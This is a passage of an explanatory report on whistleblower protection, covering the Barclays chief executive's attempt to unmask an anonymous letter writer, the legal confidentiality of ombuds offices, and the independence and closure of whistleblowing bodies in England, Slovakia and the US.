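On 5 July Staley received the whistleblowing team's monthly report for the champion. It listed two linked cases about an anonymous letter. Two days later his office asked whether the letters were whistleblowing cases, and the team confirmed that they were. Neither Staley nor his office remembers whether anyone passed this on to him.

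On 8 July the compliance department told Staley by phone that the allegations about recruitment appeared to be unsubstantiated, although the investigation had not formally finished, and that it would not try to identify the author in these circumstances. The FCA accepted that Staley misunderstood the call and thought the first letter no longer counted as whistleblowing.

On 11 July Staley told the security team that he had clearance to resume the search. He did not tell the compliance department or his fellow directors. A Barclays employee in the United States used outside contacts to trace the envelope, and by 27 July the bank knew when and where someone had bought the postage and how much it cost. The security team then tried to get video footage of the purchase. On 3 August it told Staley that it could not obtain the footage or identify the author.

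The New York State Department of Financial Services, which regulates Barclays' branch there, gave a harsher account (Hamblin, 2019, *NYDFS fines Barclays US$15 million for Staley's pursuit of informant*). The head of the whistleblowing team had urged Staley not to try to identify the authors, and believed he had agreed. The regulator also found that the bank had misled the US postal inspectors who helped with the search by telling them that the letter was "a threat to the bank" and involved "potential criminal activity", when it was about hiring an executive.

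The board did not learn of Staley's attempts until early 2017. According to a Barclays statement published by Mondo Visione, an employee had raised a concern partly about whether the bank's whistleblowing procedures were adequate. Fortune (2017) reported that the board hired the law firm Simmons & Simmons to investigate under the bank's deputy chairman, and notified the regulators.

### Which controls failed

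The whistleblowing team classified the letters well. It is hard to tell whether an anonymous author works for a bank, so the team treated reports from inside and outside the same way. A stricter reading of the policy would have left "John Q. Public" unprotected. The team also investigated the allegations and found them unsubstantiated. The senior colleagues who advised Staley on 29 June ended his first search within a day.

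The second search went ahead because the security team took the chief executive's word that he had clearance. According to New York's financial regulator, the head of the whistleblowing team had told the head of security not to try again without the compliance department's express approval. A call to that department would have exposed the mistake. But few security managers would want to ask a chief executive for proof, so it would be safer to forbid any search until the whistleblowing team has approved it in writing.

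The compliance department knew in June that the chief executive had tried to identify someone who had complained about him. This was a strong reason to tell the champion or the chairman straight away, but the board as a whole heard nothing for months. New York's regulator also found that nobody in compliance had written down the warnings to Staley. Compliance recorded the call of 8 July but noted no concerns to follow up.

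The FCA's notice does not criticise the champion. It mentions his role in these events only in connection with the monthly report, so it is unclear what he did. That report went to Staley even though one of the complaints was about him. It should have made him aware that the case was still open, but in another case a similar update could help an executive anticipate what investigators will do. Reports to a champion should therefore not go to anyone who is the subject of a complaint in them.

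Under Barclays' policy, the first letter should have gone only to the whistleblowing team, but senior managers passed it around and gave it to Staley. The bank had also exempted its most senior managers and board members from its annual whistleblowing training.

No control at the bank stopped the second search. The author stayed anonymous because the security team could not get the video.

### The penalties

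In May 2018 the FCA and the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks, fined Staley a total of £642,430. Each regulator fined him 10% of his annual income of about £4.6 million, less a 30% discount for settling early. Barclays also cut his bonus by £500,000, according to the BBC's *Barclays fined $15m for whistleblowing breach*. Together, the fines and the bonus cut came to about a quarter of his annual income.

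The UK regulators did not fine Barclays itself, but the Bank of England announced that the bank would have to report to them annually on its whistleblowing cases until the end of 2020. The reports had to include allegations against senior managers and any attempt to identify an anonymous whistleblower. The bank's champions also had to attest personally that its systems were sound. This requirement was closer to the Commission's original idea, because a champion who signs such a statement has good reason to check that it is true first.

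New York's regulator did impose a $15 million penalty on the bank, in December 2018, for failing to put in place effective governance and controls for whistleblowing. The regulator later issued guidance on whistleblowing programmes. Mayer Brown's *Consumer Finance Monthly Breakfast Briefing* (2019) lists the guidance's ten elements of a good programme, which include procedures for managing conflicts of interest.

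### Was a fine enough?

The UK regulators concluded that Staley had failed to act with due skill, care and diligence, but had not lacked integrity. The FCA held that he should have recognised his conflict of interest and left the matter to the compliance department. It treated his seniority as making the breach worse, and noted how much regulators had already published about the importance of whistleblowing. In his favour, it found that he had acted negligently rather than deliberately or recklessly, had made no profit, had a clean record, and had put consumers and investors at little or no risk of loss. The regulators did not allege that he was unfit to be chief executive, so he kept his job.

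Many people had expected more. Andrew Tyrie, who chaired the House of Commons Treasury Committee, had called the case "the first proper test" of rules meant to protect whistleblowers, according to Mondaq (2017). When the regulators announced their provisional decision, Moore (2018), in *Barclays*, asked readers of the Independent whether they would now feel confident coming forward. The Financial Reporter's *FCA to fine Barclays boss Staley over whistleblowing conduct* quoted a comment that a fine could seem "rather anti-climactic".

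The critics have a point. The finding of negligence depends on accepting that Staley misunderstood a call in which, according to the FCA, the compliance department told him it would not try to identify the author. He then told the security team he had clearance, which nobody had given him. But to show that he lacked integrity, the regulators would probably have needed evidence that he knew he was doing wrong or did not care. Written warnings from the compliance department would have made his state of mind easier to judge.

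The FCA did ban Staley from senior roles in finance in 2025, but for approving a letter to the regulator that contained misleading statements about his relationship with the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2025), a tribunal upheld both the ban and the finding that he had broken several conduct rules, including the one on integrity. The fine was about £1.1 million, close to what he had lost in fines and bonus in 2018. The two decisions are consistent, since only the second involved a breach of the integrity rule. Even so, an employee thinking of writing an anonymous letter may notice that the FCA banned Staley for misleading it but not for trying to unmask a whistleblower.

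### What the regulator found at other banks

In 2018 the FCA reviewed how a range of retail banks and some wholesale banks were applying the rules. The FCA's *Retail and Wholesale Banking* reports that every firm had appointed a suitably senior and independent champion, and that most champions understood their role. Some champions had commissioned reviews of their firm's arrangements. One had contacted whistleblowers to ask whether they had suffered for speaking up.

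The arrangements the champions oversaw were weaker. Most firms needed to document and improve how they investigated concerns, and some could not show how they would protect whistleblowers from retaliation. Most gave managers and investigators the same training as everyone else. Some wrongly told employees that they had to report a concern internally before going to the FCA, a mistake a champion could have caught by reading the staff handbook.

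The FCA concluded that champions were providing independent oversight and raising the profile of whistleblowing. This is reasonable evidence that banks took the appointment seriously, but the review mainly covered policies, annual reports and training. It does not show whether employees trusted the arrangements more or suffered less retaliation. It also does not report how many firms took part, so its references to "most" firms are hard to interpret.

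The FCA cites as good practice a firm that monitored whistleblowers' employment records for 12 to 18 months after an investigation. In 2015, the regulator had dropped a specific requirement to monitor for retaliation after respondents objected that it would be difficult and might expose people's identities. The example suggests that at least one bank found a practical way to do it. Checking pay and appraisal records also attracts less attention than interviewing a whistleblower's colleagues.

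The FCA marked the review as historical in August 2025. It last updated its whistleblowing rules in January 2026, but the champion's main duties have not changed since March 2016. In 2015 the FCA said it would consider extending the rules to firms such as stockbrokers and mortgage brokers once it could assess how well the rules worked. These firms can still choose whether to appoint a champion. The rules also do not specifically require a bank to tell its champion when somebody tries to identify an anonymous whistleblower. At Barclays, such a requirement could have involved a non-executive director before the second search began.

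## Confidentiality and legal privilege

Barclays never identified who wrote an anonymous letter, although its chief executive tried to find out. An office that knows its visitors' names has to keep them confidential, even if a court asks for them.

Suppose an engineer works for a company that makes aircraft parts under a government contract. She sees a colleague record a pass for a strength test that nobody ran, and she tells the company's ombuds. Two months later the company dismisses her and she sues. Whether either side can get evidence from the ombuds about what she said depends on how the office protects its conversations.

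### Four kinds of protection

An ombuds may never have written down a visitor's name. Under the American Bar Association's 2026 model law, ombuds are to keep no permanent records of confidential information and to destroy their notes promptly. The model law also treats calendars, phone logs and attendance lists as confidential, because an appointment can identify a visitor as easily as notes can. Without written records, there are no documents for others to obtain, but the ombuds may still remember the conversation.

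A promise of confidentiality bars an ombuds from volunteering what an employee said, but it does not prevent a judge from ordering the ombuds to disclose it. The California Institute of Technology (Caltech), for example, promised its employees that its ombuds would keep their confidences "except to the extent required by law".

A statutory duty of secrecy is set by law rather than by the employer's policy, and how much it protects depends on the wording. Iowa's law let the state ombudsman keep complaints secret, but the governor and the legislature could still demand them. The EU's whistleblowing directive has a similar exception for investigations and court cases.

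A privilege is a legal right to refuse to disclose a communication in court. It is the only one of these protections designed to defeat a subpoena, which is an order to testify or hand over documents. It covers what people said to each other but not the underlying facts, so the engineer could still ask the company for the test records and question her colleague under oath.

### When an ombuds may break confidence

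Under the model law, an ombuds may disclose confidential information in four situations:

- the ombuds judges that there is an imminent risk of serious harm
- the ombuds needs it to answer an allegation of professional misconduct in a formal proceeding
- the law expressly requires disclosure
- the visitor has given permission, so that the ombuds can help resolve the concern

The exception for imminent harm can be too narrow for a safety concern. If the untested part is already on an aircraft, the ombuds could probably warn someone. If the part is in a warehouse and will not fly until next year, the harm may be serious but not imminent, so the ombuds would need the engineer's permission or a way to raise the problem without identifying her.

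Some organisations may also stretch the exception. The International Ombuds Association's *An Overview of Ombuds Confidentiality* (2023) notes that companies may count a risk to sensitive proprietary information, such as design specifications, as an "imminent risk". An engineer could then lose her confidentiality by showing the ombuds a confidential test report. The overview adds that confidentiality may not cover planned or past crimes. Falsifying a test for a government customer could be such a crime.

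### How details identify a reporter

As with the technician's pumps, the details of a concern can identify the engineer even if the ombuds withholds her name. If the ombuds tells the quality manager that somebody saw a false entry on the night of 3 March, the manager can identify her from the rota. Quoting a phrase from one of her emails or mentioning a document that only four people had opened could also identify her. This is a particular problem in small specialist teams, such as those at AI companies.

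Removing these details can make the concern impossible to investigate. Without a date or a part number, the manager might have to search thousands of tests. As in the pump case, the ombuds could ask for a wider check, covering every strength test from that month. The engineer should see the wording before the ombuds sends it, because she is best placed to spot details that only she could have known.

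Timing can also reveal who complained. If the ombuds calls the manager an hour after the engineer argued with him about the test, the manager will guess that it was the engineer. Waiting a week would make this less likely, but it is safe only if the part will not fly in the meantime.

### The American dispute over an ombuds privilege

American courts start from the principle that the public has a right to everyone's evidence, so anyone who wants a new privilege must justify it. Rule 501 of the Federal Rules of Evidence lets federal courts recognise privileges case by case. When state law decides a civil claim, it also governs privilege, so an employee's position may depend on which law she sues under.

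*Shabazz v. Scurr* (1987), a case in federal district court in Iowa, involved a former ombudsman who wanted to share what he knew. Ray Cornell was the state's prison ombudsman in 1981, when a prisoner, Gary Tyson, was murdered during a disturbance. Cornell later became a private consultant and agreed to help Tyson's family sue prison officials, but his former office objected.

The court ruled that Cornell could not repeat what people had told him as ombudsman. It reasoned that the office could not force complainants to come forward, and that officials would be less candid if their words might be repeated in court. The privilege belonged to the office, so Cornell could not waive it. He could still use his general expertise and describe what he had observed himself, such as temperatures he had measured in a state facility.

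Cornell's office had statutory backing. *Kientzy v. McDonnell Douglas Corp* (1991) extended protection to an ombuds at a private company, the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas. Mary Kientzy, a security officer, lost her job after a disciplinary committee ruled against her, and sued for sex discrimination. She wanted to question the ombudsman, Therese Clemente, partly because a committee member who had spoken to Clemente had since died.

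The federal district court in Missouri applied a four-part test that courts trace to the legal scholar John Henry Wigmore. It asks whether:

- the person spoke in the belief that the communication would remain secret
- confidentiality is essential to the relationship
- society considers the relationship worth fostering
- disclosure would harm the relationship more than it would help the court reach the right result

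The court answered yes to all four. Clemente's office was independent of the personnel department and had even refused to show the company its files on Kientzy. The court thought that forcing Clemente to testify would destroy the trust the office depended on. Kientzy could ask the surviving committee members what they knew about her dismissal, but not what they had told Clemente. She could not question Clemente at all, even about what the dead member had said.

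Six years later, McDonnell Douglas tried to keep the same ombudsman's notes confidential and lost. Frank Carman, whom the company had laid off from its management staff, sued for age discrimination and requested Clemente's notes about him and the layoffs. The trial court denied the request, but the US Court of Appeals for the Eighth Circuit reversed that decision in *Carman v. McDonnell Douglas Corp* (1997). The Eighth Circuit's rulings bind federal trial courts in several states, including Missouri, Iowa and Nebraska.

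The appeals court agreed that resolving disputes without a lawsuit was valuable, but found that McDonnell Douglas had not shown why this required a privilege. The company had offered no evidence that ombuds resolved disputes better than other informal methods. The earlier court had noted that Clemente's office received about 4,800 communications, but the appeals court thought this figure meant little without context.

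The court also doubted that a privilege would make employees more willing to talk. It thought they were more likely to fear that an ombuds would side with the company or tell managers everything. Even without a privilege, an ombuds could promise not to do either. Managers might share less damaging information without one, but the company had not shown that they confessed much when a privilege existed.

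The court was right to ask for evidence, but its account of what employees fear is incomplete. Without a privilege, the employer can also demand the ombuds's notes in a lawsuit, and managers can learn an employee's secrets from them. This weakens a promise to keep the notes from managers. The court also considered mainly employees with their own complaints, and said less about witnesses who fear reprisals from colleagues.

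The International Ombuds Association attributes the decision partly to the fact that McDonnell Douglas had discontinued the programme and did not defend the privilege vigorously. The Association has an interest in limiting the decision's reach, but the court did say that it was not convinced by "this record", so a company with better evidence might persuade another court.

Courts have been more willing to protect public ombuds when a statute protects their work, even within the Eighth Circuit. In *Sabata v. Nebraska Department of Correctional Services* (2019), prisoners sued the state over prison conditions, and the prison department demanded emails that the state's ombuds office had sent to the prisoners' lawyers. The office listed eight emails but refused to produce them. The federal district court found the emails relevant but blocked the demand, because Nebraska law exempted the office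 from testifying or producing evidence about its work. The court also accepted that complainants might stay away for fear of retaliation.

In both *Kientzy* and *Carman*, a former employee suing the company sought disclosure, and the company opposed it. A privilege meant to encourage employees to speak can therefore deprive them of evidence when they sue.

### California, federal agencies and new laws

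California's courts cannot create new privileges, but one of them found another way to protect the confidentiality of meetings with an ombuds. In *Garstang v. Superior Court* (1995), Meg Garstang sued Caltech and three colleagues over rumours that she had traded sexual favours for promotion, and she wanted to know what people had said in meetings with the ombuds. The state's mediation law did not protect those meetings, because at the time it required a written agreement and nobody had signed one.

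The California Court of Appeal relied instead on the right to privacy in the state constitution. It acknowledged that secrecy might make it harder for Garstang to discover the truth, but decided that her colleagues' privacy mattered more. The protection was "qualified", so a court had to balance the interests in each case and could order disclosure if the need was great enough.

In 2017 the California Supreme Court rejected part of this reasoning in a case about employees' contact details. It held that the person claiming privacy must first show a legally protected interest, a reasonable expectation of privacy and a serious intrusion, and that courts had been wrong to require a compelling need every time someone sought private information. A California ombuds can still make the privacy argument but cannot count on winning.

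Federal agencies have firmer rules under the Administrative Dispute Resolution Act of 1996. Its *§ 574. Confidentiality* prohibits a neutral from volunteering what people say in a dispute resolution proceeding, and generally protects the neutral from having to reveal it in court. Neither rule applies if everyone involved consents in writing, the information is already public, or a statute requires its publication. A court can also order disclosure to prevent a manifest injustice, help establish a violation of law, or prevent harm to public health or safety, if the need is serious enough to outweigh the damage to confidence in such proceedings.

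These last grounds could easily apply to a falsified safety test. The Act also may not cover every conversation with an ombuds. A federal guide hosted by the EPA, the US environmental regulator, states only that the Act's confidentiality rules "may apply" to the use of ombuds in workplace disputes. An employee who comes alone for advice may not be taking part in a dispute resolution proceeding.

In 2023 the International Ombuds Association found no state law that expressly protected the confidentiality of organisational ombuds. The American Bar Association describes the existing rules as a "patchwork". Its model law would prevent anyone from compelling an ombuds to disclose confidential information, but only in states that adopt it.

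### Does telling the ombuds count as telling the employer?

Lawyers use "notice" to mean information that obliges an employer to act. If telling the ombuds counts as notice, the company may have to investigate as soon as an engineer describes a falsified test. The ombuds would then have to pass on what she said, and might have to name her so that investigators could question her. If that could happen, few employees would use the office to think through their options.

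Ombuds organisations therefore want the law to treat these conversations as separate from the employer. Under the Bar Association's 2004 standards, nobody should assume an organisation knows what its ombuds knows unless the ombuds has told one of the organisation's representatives. The 2026 model law says an ombuds is not an agent authorised to receive notice unless another law expressly requires it.

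The arrangement disadvantages the engineer, who may think she has reported the falsified test when legally she has not. The company can say that it did not know about the test, which weakens her claim that it dismissed her for reporting it. The company's deadline for responding to a report, if there is one, may not have started, while her deadline for suing may already be running. The company also benefits because employees can raise dangers with the office without making the company responsible for acting on them.

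An ombuds can reduce this problem without giving up confidentiality. The engineer could first discuss the falsified test privately with the ombuds, then send a dated report to someone authorised to receive it. Or the ombuds could report it for her, with her permission. The International Ombuds Association accepts that this may put the company on notice. A written report from the engineer is safer, because she can prove what it said without calling the ombuds as a witness.

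A court might treat an ombuds as the company's agent even if the company calls the office confidential, especially if the ombuds is a senior employee or has other duties. The rules also vary by setting. Under federal rules on sexual harassment issued in 2020, telling a university ombuds might not count as notice to the school, depending on the ombuds's role. In elementary and secondary schools, telling any employee, including an ombuds, did count.

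The office also has to remain separate from the organisation once a lawsuit begins. If a plaintiff asks an ombuds to preserve evidence, the International Ombuds Association advises the ombuds to reply that the office does not accept notice of claims against the organisation, and that the plaintiff must serve a subpoena on the office itself.

### The engineer's lawsuit

The engineer can testify about what she saw in the test laboratory and demand the company's own records. The evidence either side can get from the ombuds depends on the confidentiality or privilege protection that applies.

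| Protection | The ombuds's notes | The ombuds's testimony |
|---|---|---|
| No name recorded | Either side can seek any notes that exist | Either side can ask what the ombuds remembers |
| Promise of confidentiality | A court can order the ombuds to produce them | A court can order the ombuds to testify |
| Statutory secrecy | Depends on whether the law also bars court orders | Depends on whether the law also bars court orders |
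| Privilege | Neither side can normally obtain them | Neither side can normally compel it |

If she brought a federal claim in Missouri, the court would have to follow *Carman* and would probably order the ombuds to produce the notes. The notes could help her by showing that she mentioned the test to the ombuds weeks before her dismissal, but they could help the company if they mainly described a quarrel with her manager.

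Under a privilege, the engineer would lose this evidence even if she wanted the ombuds to testify. The model law does not let a visitor waive confidentiality, because it protects the office and everyone who uses it. The law also covers what an ombuds says to managers. If the ombuds had told a director about the test and the director denied it, the engineer could not make the ombuds contradict him. She could ask the director when he learned of the false entry, but she would be much better off with a copy of her own email to him.

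### Lawyers and public authorities

If the engineer had consulted her own lawyer, she could decide whether the conversation stayed confidential. In *Costco v Superior Court* (2009), the California Supreme Court explained that attorney-client privilege belongs to the client, who can refuse to disclose a confidential communication and prevent others from disclosing it. She could also waive the privilege if the conversation helped her case.

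The company's lawyer differs from an ombuds because the lawyer's client is the company. Epstein Becker Green's *Ethics Workshop Handout* (2015) includes an appeal ruling in a case against Halliburton, a defence contractor. The trial court had refused to protect employees' statements to company lawyers during an internal investigation. The appeals court held that the trial court had used the wrong test, and that the privilege can apply if legal advice was one of the investigation's significant purposes. The engineer's company might therefore be able to keep her interview out of her lawsuit, or release it against her wishes. It would have a stronger legal claim to secrecy for its lawyers' investigation than for conversations with its ombuds.

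How much a public authority can keep confidential depends on the law that created it. Nebraska's ombuds office could refuse to give evidence, while Iowa's had to open its files to the governor and legislature on request. Federal courts don't have to follow either state's rule, but the courts in *Shabazz* and *Sabata* both treated the state law as good evidence of why the office needed protection. The engineer should therefore ask an authority whether it will keep her name secret and who can demand to see her report.

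### What to tell a visitor first

The International Ombuds Association recommends that ombuds explain the limits of confidentiality aloud and ask each visitor to confirm that they understand. Before the engineer described the test, the ombuds should tell her:

- whether the conversation counts as a report to the company, and who can receive one if it does not
- which exceptions apply, including any for crimes or proprietary information
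- what the ombuds writes down, who can see it and when the office destroys it
- whether a court could order disclosure, and whether she could make the ombuds testify if she needed a witness
- that details could identify her even if the ombuds withholds her name
- that legal deadlines may keep running, and that a lawyer can advise her on them

She should also know whether she gives up a right by using the office. Marshall University tells visitors that by using its ombuds they agree never to try to compel the office to disclose information, even in a lawsuit. California State Polytechnic University in Pomona has introduced terms of use that visitors accept by using its service, according to Ombuds Blog's *Ombuds for Cal Poly Pomona Adds Terms of Service* (2025). Such terms may help an office argue that a visitor agreed to confidentiality, but they do not necessarily bind a colleague or prosecutor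 who never accepted them. If the engineer learned of such a condition only after her dismissal, she might already have given up the right to compel testimony from her best witness, the ombuds.

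## What keeps an office independent

An office can keep an employee's name confidential only as long as the people who control its files can be trusted. In December 2025 Slovakia's parliament voted to replace the country's Whistleblower Protection Office from 1 January. The office's files would have passed to a new body under an interim head chosen by the speaker of parliament. Most intermediary offices describe themselves as independent, but their independence depends on who could stop them from doing their job, and how.

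### Eight safeguards

Lawfully closing an office created by statute should take another vote in parliament, so a minister cannot quietly abolish one that has embarrassed the government. Management can close an office that it set up by its own decision, as McDonnell Douglas did with its ombuds programme.

The next three safeguards concern the head of the office. It is harder to install a friend as head when the appointment is made by someone the office never investigates. A long, non-renewable term removes the temptation to please whoever would decide on renewal. Narrow grounds for removal prevent dismissal over an unwelcome finding. Slovakia's parliament elects the head of its office for a single seven-year term, according to WeMoral's *Slovak whistleblower protection law "Zákon č. 54/2019"*, a commercial guide to the law. But an appointing body can weaken an office by delaying the appointment.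 Slovakia's office existed in law from early 2019, yet parliament did not elect its first chair, Zuzana Dlugošová, until early 2021 (The Slovak Spectator, 2021).

When an office controls its own budget and staff, others cannot weaken it by withholding money or people. Without that control, a hospital that is required to have a guardian can still allow only two hours a week for the job. A direct reporting line to the board or to parliament stops managers from softening a finding before it reaches anyone who can act on it.

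Access to documents keeps managers from hiding evidence. If an investigator has to ask the technician's manager for the pump test logs, the manager can choose which ones to hand over. The power to publish makes findings harder to ignore. Without it, the hospital could leave the pumps on the wards and nobody outside would know that anyone had objected.

The table compares the main offices by the safeguards that decide whether they survive.

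| Office | Legal basis | Who appoints and pays | Who could close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| English guardian | National requirement on NHS trusts | The trust | National bodies, by dropping the requirement |
| National Guardian's Office, until June 2026 | No statute | National health bodies | Ministers, without a new law |
| Nuclear concerns programme | No general regulation | The plant's operator | The operator, unless the NRC has ordered otherwise |
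| Bank whistleblowers' champion | FCA rules | The bank | The FCA, by changing its rules |
| Dutch Whistleblowers Authority | Statute | The government | Parliament |
| Slovak Whistleblower Protection Office | Statute | Parliament elects the head; the state pays | Parliament, within the limits of the constitution and EU law |
| US inspector general | Statute | The president or agency head appoints; Congress funds | Congress, though the president can remove the person |

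The offices closest to employees depend most on the employer. A bank chooses and pays its whistleblowers' champion, but the FCA's rules determine whether it must have one. Statutory offices are much harder for an employer to remove, but the Dutch authority still had a difficult start, and US inspectors general have still been dismissed.

### The National Guardian's Office

The National Guardian's Office sat inside the CQC, England's care regulator, and had no statute of its own. Hospitals could not close it, but the government could do so without asking Parliament to change the law.

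In July 2025 Dr Penny Dash's review of patient safety bodies recommended that hospitals and other providers take over the Office's responsibilities. NHS England would run the remaining national work alongside its other arrangements for hearing from staff. The government agreed in its ten-year health plan and concluded that the health service no longer needed a separate office.

There was duplication to remove, since both the Office and NHS England wrote policy and guidance on speaking up. The Office answered about 4,000 enquiries a year, but most concerned training, guardians' contact details or how to submit data, according to *Future of Freedom to Speak Up*, NHS England's consultation pack from early 2026. The Office also published about one review a year of a particular organisation or theme, but many people who responded to the consultation felt that these reviews had not had their intended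 effect.

The Office gave guardians confidential support 200 to 300 times a year. Some respondents to the consultation feared that, after the move, guardians would be reluctant to take the same problems to a regulator. Suppose the technician's guardian thinks the chief executive is suppressing the report on the pumps. The guardian may want advice before anyone with power over the hospital hears about it. Other respondents thought NHS England's authority would help. NHS England has promised to keep the staff who advise guardians suitably separate from its work as a body that receives whistleblowers' disclosures. This is a sensible precaution, but guardians now have to trust a division within NHS England instead of a separate office.

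Respondents could not prevent the Office's closure, because the consultation pack presented it as settled and its questions covered only how others should do the Office's work. They may have influenced some details, such as the decision to keep national psychological support for guardians, which the draft would have ended.

The Office closed on 30 June 2026. NHS England took over the foundation training, advice to guardians and support for their networks. Hospitals alone became responsible for making sure their guardians are trained, and the CQC considers this when it inspects how well a trust is led. The national register of guardians and the Office's reviews ended. NHS England plans to share lessons from casework, data and guardians' networks instead.

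The national figures will also cover fewer organisations. In 2026/27 only trusts and integrated care boards, which plan local health services, must submit case data. NHS England has paused the collection from general practices and independent providers, although most guardians work outside trusts. The employer now submits the figures, using anonymised data from the guardian, so it has more control over numbers that may embarrass it.

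NHS England replies that guardians remain central to speaking up, and the technician can still go to her guardian. The change will matter most when a guardian and a hospital's leaders are in conflict. It is too early to tell whether guardians in that position get worse help than before.

### Slovakia's attempt to replace its office

Slovakia's Whistleblower Protection Office had several safeguards that the English office lacked. It belongs to no ministry and answers only to parliament, to which it reports once a year. But it had angered the interior ministry by enforcing the protection of police investigators. Whistleblowing Monitor's *Government Abolishes Whistleblower Protection Office, Alarming EU and Civil Society* reports that the office had recently imposed a second penalty, over the reassignment of three officers. The ministry then proposed the law to replace the office.

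The interior minister, Matúš Šutaj Eštok, argued that people had been able to misuse the office to shield selected individuals from responsibility. Rádio RSI English's *House Passes Bill to Transform Whistleblower Protection Office* reported him as saying that the police investigators were the best example of the problem but not the reason for the law. The governing coalition also argued that the office's staff and budget could do more good for victims of crime, according to *Voice*, a report by the Slovak news agency TASR whose title is the name of the minister's party. The new body would have taken over victims' compensation from the justice ministry.

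A merger might have saved money, but it did not require a change of leadership. The law ended the terms of the chair and her deputy and let the speaker name an interim head until parliament elected a new one, with no deadline for the election. Opposition members of parliament argued that the new office would do much the same work as the old one, and that the law's main purpose was to remove the chair.

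The law would also have affected people who had already reported wrongdoing. Prosecutors and other authorities would have had to keep checking whether a protected whistleblower's report still qualified and had been made in good faith, and an employer could have prompted such a check. A police officer who came forward because the state promised protection might have lost it after a request from the ministry he had reported. The Public Defender of Rights of the Slovak Republic (2025) warned that this could frighten people out of speaking up.

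Whistleblowing International Network's *Slovakia U-Turns as EU Enforcement and Civil Society Prevail* (2026) gives the main dates:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 22 November 2025 | The government approves the law |
| 9 December | Parliament passes it |
| 11 December | The president vetoes it |
| 12 December | Parliament overrides the veto |
| 17 December | The Constitutional Court suspends the law |
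| 30 January 2026 | The European Commission opens a case against Slovakia |
| 17 March | Parliament repeals the law |

Parliament used a fast-track procedure. According to the opposition's petition to the court, a coalition member proposed major changes the evening before the final vote, and a parliamentary committee refused to let the office's chair speak.

The Constitutional Court of the Slovak Republic had to act before 1 January to be of much use. Its judges explained in *Uznesenie Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky PL. ÚS 19/2025-48* (2025) that a law abolishing an office achieves its purpose as soon as it takes effect, and that the old office would be hard to restore if they struck the law down a year later. In an earlier case, a law replacing the public broadcaster had taken effect on the day the challenge reached the court, and the judges decided that suspending it would not bring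 back the people who had lost their posts.

This time the court could step in even before the law was published, because it had held in 2024 that it may suspend any law parliament has finally approved. It reasoned that suspending a law that later proved valid would only delay the change, while letting through one that later proved invalid could leave whistleblowers and employers facing three sets of rules in a short time. The judges also had doubts about how parliament had passed the law, and because those doubts applied to all of it, they suspended the whole text.

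The law was repealed without the court ruling it unconstitutional. The European Commission had suspended €590 million from Slovakia's recovery plan, according to Rádio RSI English's *Government to Scrap Controversial Whistleblower Office Reform*. Prime Minister Robert Fico stood by the law but said the government had to respect the court's decision, TASR's *SaS Submits Own Bill to Repeal Law on UOO Transformation* reported. The Constitutional Court of the Slovak Republic closed its case on 6 May, after the repeal, according to its *Uznesenie Ústavného súdu Slovenskej republiky PL. ÚS 19/2025-152*. The European Commission (2026) closed its own case in July.

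The court deserves at least as much credit for the reversal as the Commission and civil society, which are credited by the Whistleblowing International Network, a group that had campaigned against the law. Without the court's suspension, the old office would have been gone four weeks before the Commission opened its case. TASR's *President Signs Amendment to Penal Code That Scraps Replacement of UOO* (2026) gives the court challenge as one reason the coalition gave up, because the delay it caused put further payments at risk. The government might have waited for a final judgment if that money had not been at stake.

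The office survived, and its dispute with the minister continued. In October 2026 Šutaj Eštok said he had asked the prosecutor general's office to withdraw the investigators' protection as soon as possible because a case connected with them had closed. The office answered that protection does not automatically end when a case does, and that a minister cannot withdraw it by making a public statement, according to Rádio RSI English's *Interior Minister Criticized Over Call to Withdraw Police Officers Whistleblower Status*.

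### The US immigration detention ombudsman

Congress created the Office of the Immigration Detention Ombudsman, part of the Department of Homeland Security, in 2019. The office handled complaints about safety, medical care and access to lawyers in American immigration detention. It served detainees, not employees, but it is a useful test of how much a statute can protect an office like this. The department confirmed in May 2026 that the office had shut, according to ABC News' *Independent agency overseeing misconduct in immigration detention facilities shut down* (2026).

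The department said Congress had closed the office by passing a new spending law. Anthony Enriquez, a lawyer at a human rights organisation that is suing the government over the closure, replied that Congress had never repealed the law requiring the office to exist. Both may be partly right, since a legislature can require an office to exist and still give it no money. But most of the office's employees had been on leave since the previous year, so it had lost most of its capacity before Congress voted on the spending law.

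A court could still order the department to reopen the office. By then, experienced staff may have found other jobs, and detainees will have gone without the office. Slovakia's Constitutional Court avoided a similar problem by acting before that country's office closed.

### What law, money and allies protect

A statute protects an office's formal existence. In Slovakia it forced the government to seek a vote in public, which gave opponents a text to challenge and a few weeks to do so. The National Guardian's Office had no such protection. However, a statute cannot ensure that staff are able to keep working, as the detention ombudsman's staff found. For that, an office needs funding that the officials it scrutinizes cannot withhold, and control over whether its staff may work.

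Outside allies can defend an office's legal basis and funding, but only if they have some power and use it in time. Slovakia's president delayed the new law by a day. The court could suspend it, and the Commission could hold back €590 million. In England, guardians and trade unions could comment on who should take over the National Guardian's work, but they could not stop the office from closing.

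An office may be protected from an employer but not from a government, or the reverse. A private hospital cannot close a public whistleblowing authority, so the technician could reasonably turn to one if she distrusted the hospital's own staff. A minister would find it hard to close a private company's ombuds office, but the company could do so at its next board meeting. Public employees face both risks at once because their employer is part of the government. The Slovak investigators, for example, worked for the ministry that proposed to replace the office protecting them.

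An office is therefore safest when its survival depends on someone it is unlikely to have to criticise. At a private employer, that could be a regulator, as it was for the outside overseers at Millstone. An office that protects a government's employees needs a defender the government does not control, such as a constitutional court, and a way to reach that defender before the office closes.

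## Measuring whether these offices work

An office can stay open for decades without achieving much, so evaluators have to check separately whether employees use it, whether their concerns get an answer, whether they are treated worse for speaking up, and whether the workplace becomes safer.

An office can succeed on one of these outcomes and fail on another. Suppose the technician tells her hospital's guardian about the fast pumps. The patient safety team might reply within a week that it will test them, but never do it. Or it might withdraw the pumps the same day, and her manager might still put her on night shifts for the rest of the year.

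| Outcome | Possible measure | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Cases per 1,000 employees | Rises with trust, but also with trouble |
| Answers | Share of concerns that get a reasoned reply by a set date | A quick reply may be a poor one |
| No detriment | Pay, shifts and departures of reporters, compared with similar colleagues | Misses ostracism |
| Safety | Days until somebody removes a confirmed danger | Misses dangers that nobody reported |

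The national figures on English guardians cover how much staff use them and detriment to staff who speak up. They do not show how many concerns got an answer or how many dangers hospitals removed. The concerns programme at Millstone kept better records of outcomes because it closed a case only when the repair was done.

### More trust or more trouble

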